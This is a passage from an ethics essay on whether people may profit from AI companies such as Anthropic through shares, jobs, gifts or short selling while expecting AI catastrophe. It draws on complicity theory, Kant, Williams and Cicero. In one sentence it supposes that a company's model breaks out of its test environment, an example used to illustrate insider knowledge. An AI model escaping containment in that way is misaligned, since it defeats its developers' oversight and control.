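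Nobody can measure changes that small, so it may help to compare the harm a dollar does at the company with the good a dollar does at a safety group. On the middle estimate of how purchases affect share prices, buying $100 of Anthropic's existing shares brings the company about $2. The donor gains 50 units by holding the shares, so she breaks even if each of those two dollars does 25 units of harm. A dollar given to safety does 2 units of good on average, so to cancel her gain, a dollar at the company would have to do 12.5 times as much harm as a dollar at the safety group does good.

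That leaves a wide margin for someone who thinks safety work is effective. The margin is much narrower for someone who thinks, as Lawrence did in his debate with Ben, that research meant to make AI safer often makes it more useful. An early investor in a start-up that can't find other funding has almost no margin, because the start-up might receive her whole $100. She would then break even if each dollar it received did only a quarter as much harm as a dollar spent on safety does good.

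### Whether AI shares are a good hedge

Mission hedging with AI shares works only if their prices rise with the danger. They might, if the danger comes from rapid progress at the company whose shares the donor owns. But if a reckless rival makes the breakthrough, her company may lose its customers, and if a serious accident leads to strict regulation, AI shares may fall just as people become most frightened. She would then do 50 units less good than if she had held cash, as the last row of the table shows. Because the possible gain and loss are the same size in this example, the hedge is worthwhile only if she thinks prices are more likely than not to rise with the danger.

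The gains also have to arrive while money can still reduce the danger, but share prices might keep rising after it is too late to help. If a dollar then does no good in the dangerous world, the donor does 25 units of good on average with the shares and 50 with cash.

A less obvious problem is that many AI safety funders hold the same shares. If AI companies prosper, Anthropic's founders and employees will have enormous sums to give away, and they may already have funded the best safety projects. An outside donor would then have more money, but each extra dollar would do less good. If AI shares collapse, those funders will be much poorer, and her money might do more good than usual. So she might do better to hold investments unrelated to AI. The head of the charity Wild Animal Initiative told the KSL story's reporter that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one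 funder. The movement lost a major backer when Sam Bankman-Fried went to prison for cryptocurrency fraud.

Finally, the donor has to be able to sell or give away shares in time. Anthropic's lock-up covers both, and KSL reports that many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the decisive moment came in February, they would own valuable shares but could fund little with them. onvista's *Anthropic* (2026) warns that large sales by early shareholders could push the price down, so even in spring employees might get less than they expect.

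A promised gift can sometimes help before the donor pays it, because other funders who expect the money can spend their own sooner. In July the funder Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. However, GiveWell mostly supports global health. A funder that spends early will also have less left for later if the promised money doesn't arrive.

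### What Anthropic's founders and employees have promised

The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. That share was worth $112 billion at the offering price, but its value changes with the share price. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, so the promised shares were worth about $99 billion when the price was near $73 in late November and about $170 billion at $126 on 4 December.

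The prospectus describes the promise as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Dario Amodei first made the promise in a January essay, arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. Helping people who lose their jobs to AI would be a good use of the money, but it would do little to prevent extinction.

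UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have also pledged shares worth about $23 billion. Anthropic matches share donations three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff, which could add another $53 billion.

The most clearly documented completed gifts are much smaller. Employees gave shares to charity in August 2026, and Anthropic matched them in October with about 28 million shares worth $2 billion, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. If the match was between one for one and three for one, the employees gave between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion.

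Anthropic has also issued nearly 847 million shares to its own Public Benefit Fund. The board can add up to another 2% of the company each time the share price rises by 50%, which gives the fund something like a mission hedge. But The New Indian Express's *From Carnegie to Claude* points out that the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic and, unlike a charitable foundation, doesn't have to pay out a minimum amount each year. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

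| Source of the money | What has happened so far | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | Promised | $112 billion |
| Employees' further gifts | Promised | $23 billion |
| Company's match for those gifts | Shares reserved | $53 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | Shares moved to a subsidiary | $70 billion |
| Employees' gifts in August | Given | $0.7 billion to $2 billion |
| Company's match for the August gifts | Given | $2 billion |

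The completed gifts in the table come to between 1% and 2% of the rest. The company has only just listed and most of the shares are still locked up, so this isn't evidence of bad faith. But anyone who defends the profits by pointing to the gifts is mostly relying on a forecast of what several thousand people will do. Those people may also give to causes that do a great deal of good but don't make AI any safer. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, expects some of the new money to go to causes that most donors overlook, including wild animals.

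The founders would probably not use this form of the altruistic defence, because in their view Anthropic does no net harm that their gifts would need to offset.

### Taking a harmful job in order to give

The altruistic defence can look surprisingly strong for an employee. On the pessimistic assumptions used earlier for a worker with $40 million in shares, she adds about 1 in a million to the risk of extinction after allowing for the chance that someone else would have done her job. If she gives all the money to safety work, she breaks even as long as $40 million lowers the risk by 1 in a million, or one percentage point for every $400 billion. That isn't an absurd hope. (A researcher who adds ten times as much danger would need a percentage point for every $40 billion.)

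She also has to consider what else she could do. If she could earn $5 million elsewhere without adding to the danger, and the first few million dollars would fund the best safety projects, the extra $35 million might not make up for the harm she does. And she might achieve more by working on safety herself.

MacAskill, who had defended such jobs for people who donate the salary, later wrote a more cautious essay with Todd for 80,000 Hours. They concluded that taking a job that does serious direct harm is nearly always a mistake, even if the benefits seem greater. Part of their argument is that nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, and many plausible theories forbid serious harm for the sake of a greater good. They also argue that people can talk themselves into overestimating the benefits, and that there is usually another well-paid job that does less damage.

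This advice doesn't clearly rule out working for an AI company, because people disagree about whether that work is seriously harmful. But it is a problem for someone who uses cash-out reasoning, since she already believes that the technology will probably end in catastrophe. Bankman-Fried's case is a warning about the kind of reasoning that MacAskill and Todd had in mind. MacAskill introduced him to the idea of earning money to give it away, and he became one of the movement's largest donors before his fraud came to light. Fraud is very different from a legal job at an AI company, but a person who expects to do enormous good with money can find it easy to excuse how she gets it.

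### Whether a gift makes up for the harm

Even if a donor does more good than harm, the people she harms may not be the people she helps. In the village behind the dyke, each cartload of gravel costs every household $2 in expected flood damage. If the villager who digs spends her $50 on sandbags that reduce the chance of a flood by twice as much as her digging raised it, every household ends up $2 better off. If she instead gives the $50 to a hospital in another town, where it does $500 of good, the total benefit is larger, but each of her neighbours is still $2 worse off. They could reasonably complain that she put them at greater risk to fund somebody else's treatment.

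The philosopher John Broome defends carbon offsets with an argument that applies better to the sandbags than to the hospital. Someone who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and prevents the emission of another leaves the atmosphere as it was, so in his view she has done no harm overall.

Gifts to AI safety can resemble sandbags when the danger is extinction, because everyone shares that risk and a worker who lowers it by more than she raised it leaves everyone safer. But the comparison fails for smaller catastrophes. If an AI model she helped to train lets someone engineer an epidemic, paying for research into the next model doesn't compensate the families of the dead. The comparison also fails if her gifts go to another cause, however good. Even when it holds, her neighbours bear the risk from her digging whether or not the sandbags work, and she is asking them to trust her estimate that the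 sandbags will.

### Whether giving makes people behave worse

Some people worry that giving might make a person less careful about the harm she does, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. In a small study from 2009, Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin asked students to write a story about themselves using either flattering words, such as "generous", or neutral ones. The students could then give money to charity. Those who used the flattering words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for those who used neutral words.

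Irene Blanken and three colleagues tried three times to replicate results from that paper, with 105, 150 and 940 people, and didn't find the effect. A later review by Blanken and others, covering 91 studies of moral licensing, found a modest average effect. But researchers are more likely to publish positive results, and when Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, the estimated effect fell by almost half with one method and disappeared with another.

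An experiment by the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni is closer to the situation at Anthropic. They hired more than 3,000 people for short jobs and told some of them that the employer gave to charity. About 20% more of the workers shirked when they were told this. That suggests licensing can matter in some workplaces, but cheating an employer over a small task is very different from building dangerous AI. The failed replications are also a good reason not to assume that generous employees will be careless.

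A financial conflict of interest seems a more serious worry than licensing. An employee who plans to donate her Anthropic shares can give more to charity if the price rises, so she may be reluctant to support a law that would lower it. Her motive would be unselfish, which could make the bias harder for her to notice. The charities have the same problem. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that they "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". If groups that ought to criticise AI companies come to depend on the value of those companies' shares, a large gift could leave the public less safe.

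### Money that people keep

The altruistic defence covers only the money a person gives away. If the worker with $40 million gives $4 million to safety and keeps the rest, she has to offset the same amount of danger with a tenth of the money, so her giving must cut the risk by a percentage point for every $40 billion. Perhaps she can still manage that, and the world is then better off than if she had refused the job. But she needs a different argument, such as a personal prerogative, for keeping the other $36 million, which would do more good if she gave it too. At the offering price, Anthropic's founders would keep about $4 billion each after giving away 80%, and they would also need a different argument for keeping that money.

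The case for mission hedging can reverse when an investor wants the money for herself. If the dangerous world ends in extinction, she should prefer to be rich in the safe one, where she will live to spend the money. Shares that pay $150 in the dangerous world and $50 in the safe one would then be a poor choice.

A donor who wants the money to go to safety can have a nonprofit hold the shares. The nonprofit that now holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake will have more to give if the shares rise, and the couple can't later decide to spend the money on themselves. Many Anthropic employees have so far only promised to give, and will have to decide again when they can sell their shares.

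## Objections and defences that do not turn on consequences

A person can wrong someone without leaving him worse off. A man who secretly reads his sister's diary and finds nothing interesting in it has done her no damage, but she can still complain. Now suppose that replacement is complete, so that if an engineer had declined a job at an AI company, somebody equally able would have started on the same morning and trained the same models. Nobody is in more danger because she took the job, but that doesn't establish the fourth premise of cash-out reasoning, that she wrongs nobody.

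### Gambling with other people's lives

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a passenger travelling by taxi with her two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to rise for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. She would obviously refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 had to decide whether OpenAI should release its GPT-5 model. A new AI model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might kill eight billion people rather than four, and nobody knows the probability. Unlike Altman, the driver asks the passenger before taking the risk.

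No catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5, but that doesn't show that the decision to release it was acceptable, just as landing safely would not vindicate the driver. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in 1945, as a precedent. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but in their report they still called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead without certainty that the atmosphere would not ignite.

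One objection is that people who bear a serious risk should have some say when somebody else takes it for gain. If each of them had a veto, nobody could build a power station or an airport, but without one, some people will bear the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström takes this dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit large engineering projects. He asks instead for democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where the danger from AI is a central issue.

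Some risks don't seem to need even that. Every driver puts pedestrians at risk without asking them, but the risk is tiny, and nearly everyone gains from a rule that lets people drive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in return for what AI might bring. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each AI release separately. At 2% each, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases is about 49% (0.98³⁵).

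A defender of AI companies can reply that the benefits might be large enough for people to accept the risk. Jumping the canal might be sensible if a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were on the other side. An optimist can make a similar argument about the diseases AI might cure, but someone who expects the technology to go very badly can't, because by her own forecast the passengers would be right to refuse.

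It is less clear that a single engineer imposes the risk. An engineer could impose it even if someone else would have done the same work, just as the passengers' complaint is against the taxi driver who made the jump, even if the next driver at the rank might have made it too. But most engineers don't decide whether their company trains or releases a model. They are more like a mechanic who tunes the engine for the jump, knowing what the driver intends. The passengers could reasonably object to the mechanic too, but for helping with the jump rather than making it. A cleaner who vacuums the seats and an investor in the taxi firm are less directly involved, and somebody who bets that the firm will lose money has no part in the jump.

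The objection to imposing risk therefore applies directly to the people who decide to take that risk, such as executives and perhaps some senior researchers. It applies to anyone else only if helping those people is also wrong.

### Responsibility for what a group does

About 8,000 airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people. No single airman made a difference, since the city would have burned without him. Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, argues that each airman is still accountable for the firestorm, because a person who intentionally does her part in a joint project is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference her own part makes.

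A person can be part of a project without wanting it to succeed. Smith (2014), in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, gives the example of an employee who cares only about her own job and salary, but whose work helps the company achieve its aims. An engineer who stays for the shares is in much the same position, and she remains part of the project even if she privately thinks AI will end badly.

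Accountability can take forms other than punishment. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the airmen owed something more like regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace with Germany after the war. An airman who said he didn't care what had happened, because he had no effect on the number of deaths, would be morally defective. An AI engineer can't leave all of this until after a catastrophe, because extinction would leave nobody to feel regret. But if she would have good reason to regret contributing to a catastrophe, she already has some reason not to contribute.

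Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, objects that Kutz spreads responsibility too widely. In her example, Manu overhears that his workmates plan to play rugby in a park, and finds some picnickers in the way. If he politely asks them to move, he has played a small part in the game. But if he shouts at them, kicks their plates and spits in their salad, Kutz's account seems to make the workmates accountable for that too, although they never asked for his help. Kutz could avoid this implication by holding each person responsible for the joint result but not for everything the others do to bring it about. An engineer would then be responsible for the models she and her colleagues built together, but not for a colleague's misconduct.

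A harder case for Kutz is a person who means to take part but contributes nothing. Suppose an airman's engine failed on the runway. He might deserve blame for what he intended, but it seems odd to hold him responsible for the deaths of people his bombs never reached. Responsibility therefore seems to require some causal contribution. This doesn't help the replaceable engineer, because a person can contribute to a result without making a difference to it. If her code is in the model, she helped to build it, even if someone else's code would otherwise have been there.

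### An engineer, a cleaner and a shareholder

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, hold that complicity does require a contribution, or at least an act that could have been one. They call people who cooperate in a wrong co-principals, each of whom bears full responsibility for it. A complicit person makes a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits, and can be more or less complicit.

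Lawford-Smith sets out the four things that determine how much blame she deserves: how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her own act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. To be responsible, she must act voluntarily, and she must know (or be in a position where she should know) that she is contributing and that the project is wrong. *What is complicity?*, a summary of the framework, draws out two implications. Bank tellers whom robbers force to help are complicit in the robbery but not blameworthy, because they have no choice. And a person can deserve blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose at all. A simple formula with both features is:

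blame = responsibility × (badness × contribution + shared purpose)

Lepora and Goodin assess the contribution itself by asking six questions, and they suggest combining the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The table applies these questions to three people who profit from an AI company.

| Question | Engineer who trains models | Office cleaner | Shareholder who bought on the stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
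| How essential is her contribution? | Fairly, as part of a team | Hardly | Hardly |
| How close is it to the harm? | Close | Distant | Distant |
| Can she undo it? | Not once the model exists | There is little to undo | Mostly, by selling |
| Does she repeat it? | Daily | Daily | Only when she buys |
| Does she help to make the plans? | Sometimes | No | No, apart from a weak vote |
| Do she and the company respond to each other? | Yes | Barely | Only through the share price |

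The engineer scores highest on almost every question. The cleaner and the shareholder contribute about equally little, but they may not deserve equal blame. Suppose the wrong has a badness of 10 and each person's contribution is 0.01. The cleaner doesn't care whether the company succeeds and has few other jobs to choose from, so her responsibility is 0.5 and her shared purpose is 0. Her blame is 0.5 × (10 × 0.01) = 0.05. The shareholder chose freely and hopes the company will develop AI as fast as it can, so her responsibility is 1 and her shared purpose is 0.5. Her blame is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, or twelve times the cleaner's. The numbers are invented, but it does seem right that wanting the company to succeed can make someone more blameworthy than cleaning its offices does.

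Kutz has more trouble separating the cleaner from the engineer, since both knowingly do their part for the same company. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers a rival account that may help. On this account, a person can be complicit because her professional role depends on the principles of the organisation she works for. A cleaner could do the same job at a hospital, whereas the job of making the most capable AI models more capable exists only because some companies have decided to build such models.

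All these accounts assume that the company is doing something wrong. If Dario Amodei is right that Anthropic makes AI safer, its staff are not complicit in any wrong, and an engineer who sincerely but mistakenly believes him has at least a partial excuse. An engineer who expects the company's work to end in catastrophe has a much weaker excuse. She could argue that the company is replaceable too, so it wrongs nobody either. But the taxi driver could say the same, and his passengers would still have a legitimate complaint against him.

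Kutz treats shareholders more gently than employees. In *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* (2010) he begins from the principle that "participation means implication". Smith explains that Kutz doesn't think people do wrong by buying shares, but does think they should pay for the harm a company does when the company can't, in proportion to the shares they hold. The law currently limits a shareholder's loss to what her shares are worth. Suppose somebody used Anthropic's models to engineer an epidemic that did $10 trillion of damage, and the company could pay none of it. A person with $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1.7 trillion would owe about $59,000 under Kutz's rule, whereas today she could lose at most $10,000. The shares are attractive partly because other people would bear the rest of the loss.

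Smith objects that many shareholders don't meaningfully take part in particular companies. An investor in an index fund can't leave one company out, and members of a pension scheme often can't choose the manager or find out what the scheme owns. In Smith's view, these people participate in the stock market as a whole and should answer only for whatever they gain from wrongdoing. This seems fair to the pension saver but too lenient on someone who picks Anthropic because she expects it to win the race to build advanced AI.

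An investor who sells her whole stake stops participating, though she is still responsible for what she did before. A short seller doesn't participate at all.

### Whether everyone could act on the same plan

Immanuel Kant proposed a test that doesn't depend on the effects of any single act. A person states her plan, which Kant calls her maxim, and imagines everyone acting on it. She asks whether she could still carry out the plan in that world and, if so, whether she could rationally want to live there. In Kant's best-known example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. If everyone in need of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow.

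The maxim of cashing out is something like "When I expect a technology to end in catastrophe, I will profit from it, then leave before the harm." A shareholder leaves by selling, but if everyone shared her forecast and acted on her plan, nobody would buy her shares at a good price. She needs buyers who don't reason as she does, much as the dishonest borrower needs other people to keep their promises.

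This objection may prove too much. Everyone could buy shares while working and sell them in retirement, since people retire at different times. But someone who sells because the price looks too high needs a buyer who disagrees. The plan would fail if everybody thought the price was too high, yet few people think it immoral. A poker player who sits down only with weaker players has the same problem, since the weaker players can't all do likewise.

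A plan is therefore not always wrong just because not everybody could carry it out. Kant's borrower does something worse, because his plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it. A poker player can announce that he intends to win. An investor can say openly that she expects the price to fall, and somebody who disagrees may still buy. So selling out before a catastrophe doesn't fail Kant's test merely because it needs an optimistic buyer, although it might fail if the seller deceives him. Shorting also passes if the short seller deceives nobody.

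For an employee, the maxim passes the first stage but probably fails the second. It passes the first because she doesn't need a buyer to draw her salary, and AI companies would have plenty of staff if everyone acted as she does. ("Leave before the harm" means very little here, since quitting the company wouldn't protect her from an extinction.) But she probably can't want a world in which everyone who foresees the catastrophe helps to build the technology. Whatever chance she has of a long life depends partly on critics, regulators and researchers who hold back, so she is exempting herself from a rule she wants others to follow.

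She could answer that the catastrophe would come even if everybody who foresaw it refused to take part. That would remove the inconsistency, but it is a much stronger claim than that her own refusal would achieve nothing. She might also narrow the maxim to "I will take the job only if someone equally good would otherwise do it." Kant's test applies to a person's actual plan, so she should ask whether she would turn down the job and its shares if nobody else could do it. If she would still accept, that condition is not part of her maxim.

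### Keeping gains that come from a wrong

A person can gain from a risk without imposing it or helping anyone else impose it. Suppose a corrupt official cancels Ben's licence to trade at a market, and his customers move to Anna's stall. Anna gains $10,000 and Ben loses $30,000. She has done nothing wrong, but there is something unattractive about her keeping the money while he is left with his loss.

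Butt, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, defends the principle that a person who involuntarily benefits from injustice can owe something to its victims. On one common version, if Anna involuntarily gains $10,000 from an injustice that costs Ben $30,000, she should give him the $10,000 but has no special duty to cover the other $20,000. Lawford-Smith cites Avia Pasternak's view that a person who seeks out such a gain, or fails to avoid one she could reasonably avoid, may owe the victims more than she gained.

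*The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) is more sceptical and argues that people who innocently benefit from injustice have a strong duty to give up the gain only when other factors are present. Anna could point out that Ben is no worse off than a trader who lost his stall in a storm, whom she has no special duty to compensate. On this view, it is hard to argue that a pension saver owes much. If $700 of her savings comes from the rise in Anthropic's shares, she would owe at most $700, and it isn't obvious that she owes anything.

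The duty is more plausible for people who profit deliberately. Goodin and Pasternak argue in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing* that even someone who can't avoid a benefit may do wrong by forming certain intentions to gain from it. Much depends on which intentions count. An undertaker in a violent town expects to profit from murders, but he would presumably be glad if they stopped. He would be worse if he chose the town for its murders and hoped they would continue. Likewise, a short seller may believe only that AI shares are overpriced. If she buys put options in the hope that a disaster will kill thousands and wreck the market, she is more like the undertaker who hopes for murders, though she still doesn't make the disaster more likely.

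Gains can also look tainted when no individual has acted wrongly. In *Benefiting from Failures to Address Climate Change*, Lawford-Smith imagines that emissions cause serious damage only if they cross a threshold. Each country reasonably but mistakenly believes that too few others will make the cuts needed to prevent this, so none is obliged to cut alone. No country is culpable, but Lawford-Smith still finds a moral ill. AI companies might be in a similar position if each reasonably believed that its rivals would carry on regardless. Complicity would then be hard to establish with no wrongdoer, but people who grew rich from the failure might still owe something to those it harmed.

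Cashing out is odd because the gain comes before the harm. If the taxi driver jumps the gap safely and collects a $20 bonus for being early, his passengers might reasonably think he shouldn't keep it, even though they lost nothing. After an extinction, no victims would be left to receive anything, so someone who accepts a duty to give up such gains would have to act on it early, for instance by spending them on reducing the danger. This is an objection to keeping the money rather than to taking it, whether it came from a salary, a rising share price or a well-timed sale.

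### The chemist who refuses

In 1973 Bernard Williams described a pure case of the choice people face when someone else will do a job if they refuse it. George, a chemist, has just finished his doctorate and can't find work, and his poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife has to support the family, and because they have small children, the strain is harming all of them. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons.

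George says he can't accept because he opposes these weapons. The older man replies that he isn't keen on them either, but George's refusal won't close the laboratory. If George turns the job down, it will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal. The older man admits that this worries him and is partly why he is making the offer. George is devoted to his wife, who sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

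If only results mattered, George should obviously accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would develop more slowly. Williams thought that judging by results alone makes the decision look far too easy. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others will do if we refuse. People also build their lives around commitments, and opposing these weapons is one of George's. Williams called it an attack on George's integrity to require him to abandon it whenever someone else's plans make that useful, because his actions would then no longer come from his own convictions.

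The usual reply is that George is being morally self-indulgent, because he keeps his hands clean while his children suffer and a more dangerous man does the research. Williams answered this charge in a later essay by distinguishing someone who refuses because he cares about the weapons and what they do to people from someone who refuses because he cares about being the sort of person who refuses. Only the second is self-indulgent, because his attention has shifted from the weapons to himself. This is a good answer to the charge about motives, but George's refusal still has the same consequences for his children and for the research.

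Integrity bears on the fourth premise somewhat differently from complicity. If George takes the job, he may betray himself, but it doesn't follow that he wrongs anybody else. The integrity argument therefore gives him a reason to decline, which may or may not be decisive, but gives the zealous chemist none. This awkwardly leaves the person with fewer scruples freer to take the job, though the other objections still apply to him.

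For people who profit from AI, much depends on how important their forecasts are to them. Someone who has campaigned for years to stop the technology would give up something important by joining a developer, and probably also by investing her savings in one. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 60% in a survey, but has never acted on that belief, may have no comparable commitment to betray. Betting on a fall in AI shares is easier to reconcile with opposing the technology. Few AI engineers would find refusal as hard as George does, since they could usually feed their families by working somewhere else.

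### How far a person may favour herself

A defender of cashing out can accept that some of these complaints have force but deny that a person must always give way to them. Samuel Scheffler developed this defence in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He argued that people could rarely pursue their own projects or look after the people they love if they always had to do whatever was best overall, so he proposed a personal prerogative. In a simple version, a person may do what suits her unless others lose more than *M* times what she gains, where *M* is greater than 1.

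If replacement is complete, the engineer leaves nobody worse off, so she doesn't need a prerogative to excuse the effects of her work. The prerogative only has to outweigh her complicity. It seems to do so easily for a cleaner, who is only slightly complicit and needs the wages. Whether it does so for an engineer who trains the models is less clear, though *M* might also give her interests extra weight against the complicity objection.

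The prerogative matters more if replacement is incomplete. In the earlier example with 80% replacement, a worker with $40 million in shares caused 8,000 expected deaths. If each death counts as $1 million of harm, the total is $8 billion, so *M* would have to be at least 200 for the prerogative to permit the work. That is high, but the same *M* would let someone keep $5,000 instead of spending it to save a stranger's life, and many decent people live roughly like that.

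But an *M* of 200 would apparently also let him kill a stranger for $5,000. Shelly Kagan made this objection to Scheffler in 1984. Scheffler's theory had no separate rule against doing harm, so its permission to put oneself first covered harming people as well as not helping them. Scheffler later considered narrowing the permission so that it gives people more freedom to withhold help than to do harm, and most deontologists would insist on a limit like this.

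With this limit, the prerogative defends some of the four ways of profiting better than others. An engineer who trains dangerous models is contributing to harm, so the prerogative gives her little defence. A short seller, or a shareholder who sells what she already owns, mostly profits without adding to the danger, so she may put herself first much more freely. Someone who buys AI shares on the stock market falls in between, because the help she gives the company is small and indirect. The prerogative only permits a person to favour herself, so it can't support the strong conclusion that she *should* take the money, although her duties to her family might.

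A parent owes her children things she doesn't owe strangers. She may spend her savings on her daughter's operation even if the same money would save several other children abroad. But she may not steal another child's medicine to treat her daughter, except perhaps in desperate need. Duties to family mostly affect how a person uses what she is already entitled to take, and only slightly expand what she may take. They also give her a reason to worry about the technology, since the catastrophe would endanger her own children too.

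### Fear of destitution

Desperate need is usually an excuse, which means that the person has done something wrong but doesn't deserve the usual blame for it. Lawford-Smith's example is a person who buys a sweatshop T-shirt because she is too poor to buy one from elsewhere. In Lepora and Goodin's framework, her poverty makes the act less voluntary and so partly reduces her responsibility, much as the bank tellers' responsibility falls to zero. An office cleaner who would struggle to find another job also has this excuse, though she contributes so little that she hardly needs it.

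An engineer who fears joining a permanent underclass is harder to excuse. The harm she fears is serious, but it lies in the future, may never happen, and might be avoidable in other ways. If another technology company would pay her $300,000 a year, she can save a good deal without helping to build what she thinks will end in catastrophe. A sincere fear still gives her some excuse, even if she exaggerates the danger, but less of one when she has the time and education to check.

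Fear of destitution also excuses someone only until she has enough money to avoid it. An engineer who stays until she has $4 million, enough to support the family in the earlier example for fifty years, might honestly say she was frightened for her children. That fear doesn't explain why she then stays for another $36 million. Greed might explain it, but greed doesn't make her choice any less voluntary.

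An employee's wealth is an imperfect guide to her motives, because unvested shares can make her look rich while she has little to spend. Another may have plenty of money but depend on the job for her right to stay in the country. If quitting would mean taking her children back to a war, she has a far better excuse than a colleague with the same shares and an American passport.

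## What a person who profits owes to buyers and the public

Selling shares before a market crash passes the loss to the buyer. If an employee sells 1,000 Anthropic shares at $126 and the price then halves, the buyer loses $63,000 that she would have lost. The buyer might be a hedge fund that studied the price carefully, or an index fund investing for savers who never considered it.

But she can't be sure the price will fall. The Anthropic staff who sold at $25.91 in April 2026 gave up a nearly fivefold gain to their buyers. A buyer who loses money therefore needs grounds for complaint beyond the loss itself, such as that the seller misled him or hid something she should have told him.

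If everyone dies two years after a sale of shares, and prices don't crash before then, the buyer loses little by having bought. His shares become worthless, but so would any money he had kept in the bank, so he loses only the chance to spend that money before he dies. He has a much bigger complaint against anyone who helped cause the catastrophe, but he would have it whether or not he bought shares. The duty to buyers therefore mostly concerns sellers who expect prices to fall while people are still alive.

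### The grain merchant at Rhodes

More than two thousand years ago, philosophers were arguing about what a seller must reveal. In the third book of *De Officiis* (*On Duties*), the Roman statesman Cicero imagines a famine at Rhodes. An honest merchant arrives from Alexandria with grain that he can sell at a very high price. On the way he passed other grain ships bound for Rhodes. If he tells the Rhodians, they will pay him less. He would tell them if he thought silence was wrong, but he isn't sure that it is.

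Two Stoic philosophers disagree about the case. Diogenes of Babylon thinks a seller must declare the defects the law requires him to and must not misrepresent anything, but may otherwise get the best price he can. He distinguishes concealing a fact from not revealing it, since nobody has to tell other people everything that would be useful to them. His pupil Antipater replies that human beings belong to a natural fellowship and should treat the community's interest as their own, so the buyer should know everything the seller knows. Diogenes asks whether this fellowship leaves any room for private property. If it doesn't, he argues, people should give things away rather than sell them.

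Diogenes and Antipater have the same argument about a man selling a house that only he knows is unhealthy, full of vermin and likely to collapse. Diogenes points out that the seller didn't force the buyer to buy, or even advise him to, and thinks it would be absurd for an auctioneer to announce that a house is unsanitary. Antipater thinks that letting a buyer rush into such a mistake amounts to deliberately leading him astray.

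Cicero sides with Antipater in both cases. He accepts that silence alone isn't concealment. But in his view, a person conceals what he knows if he tries, for his own profit, to keep it from people who would benefit from knowing it. By that definition, the merchant should have mentioned the ships.

Antipater's view would require an investor who expects a crash to explain her reasons to her buyer in full. Diogenes would let her say nothing, as long as she didn't talk the shares up. Cicero's definition depends on what she knows. The merchant had seen the ships, but someone selling AI shares usually has only a forecast, based on public information, that many well-informed people reject. If she told her buyer that she expected AI to end badly, he would learn only that she holds a well-known opinion.

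In another respect the merchant is easier to defend than some insiders, because he did nothing to cause the famine. An engineer who sells shares in a company whose unsafe models she helped build is partly responsible for the danger, as the owner of the rotten house would be if he had put in the timber himself.

### Telling an opinion from a secret

A real lawsuit that Cicero describes is closer to insider trading. The augurs, priests who looked for omens from a hill in Rome, ordered Tiberius Claudius Centumalus to pull down the tall parts of his house because they blocked the view. He put the house up for sale at once and didn't mention the order. Publius Calpurnius Lanarius bought it, received the same order, obeyed, and then discovered that Claudius had known about it. The judge made Claudius pay for the buyer's loss.

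A researcher might have similar knowledge if she saw her company's next model break out of its test environment and realised that the release would slip by a year. Her buyer couldn't find this out however carefully he studied the company. But if a colleague thinks AI shares cost too much after reading the same public reports as everyone else, the buyer can read those reports too and may simply disagree with her, as happens in many trades.

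Many employees fall between these two. Someone who works with the models every day may have no single secret to tell but still know things outsiders don't, such as how frightened her managers are. She could ask herself whether a well-read outsider would offer a lower price if he heard everything behind her forecast. If he would, some of what she calls her opinion is private knowledge.

### What American law forbids

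American law is closer to Diogenes's view than to Antipater's. In 1815 the New Orleans merchant Hector Organ learned, before most of the city, that the war with Britain was over. He bought a large amount of tobacco before the news could raise its price. The Supreme Court held in 1817 that he had no duty to volunteer the news, although he wasn't allowed to mislead the seller.

A company's employees have a stricter duty, because the law treats them as owing loyalty to its shareholders. In outline, an employee may not trade the company's shares on material, non-public information unless she discloses it first. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both how likely it is and how large its effect would be, so even an unlikely disaster can count. Since an employee usually isn't free to publish her employer's secrets,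 in practice she has to wait until the information is public before trading.

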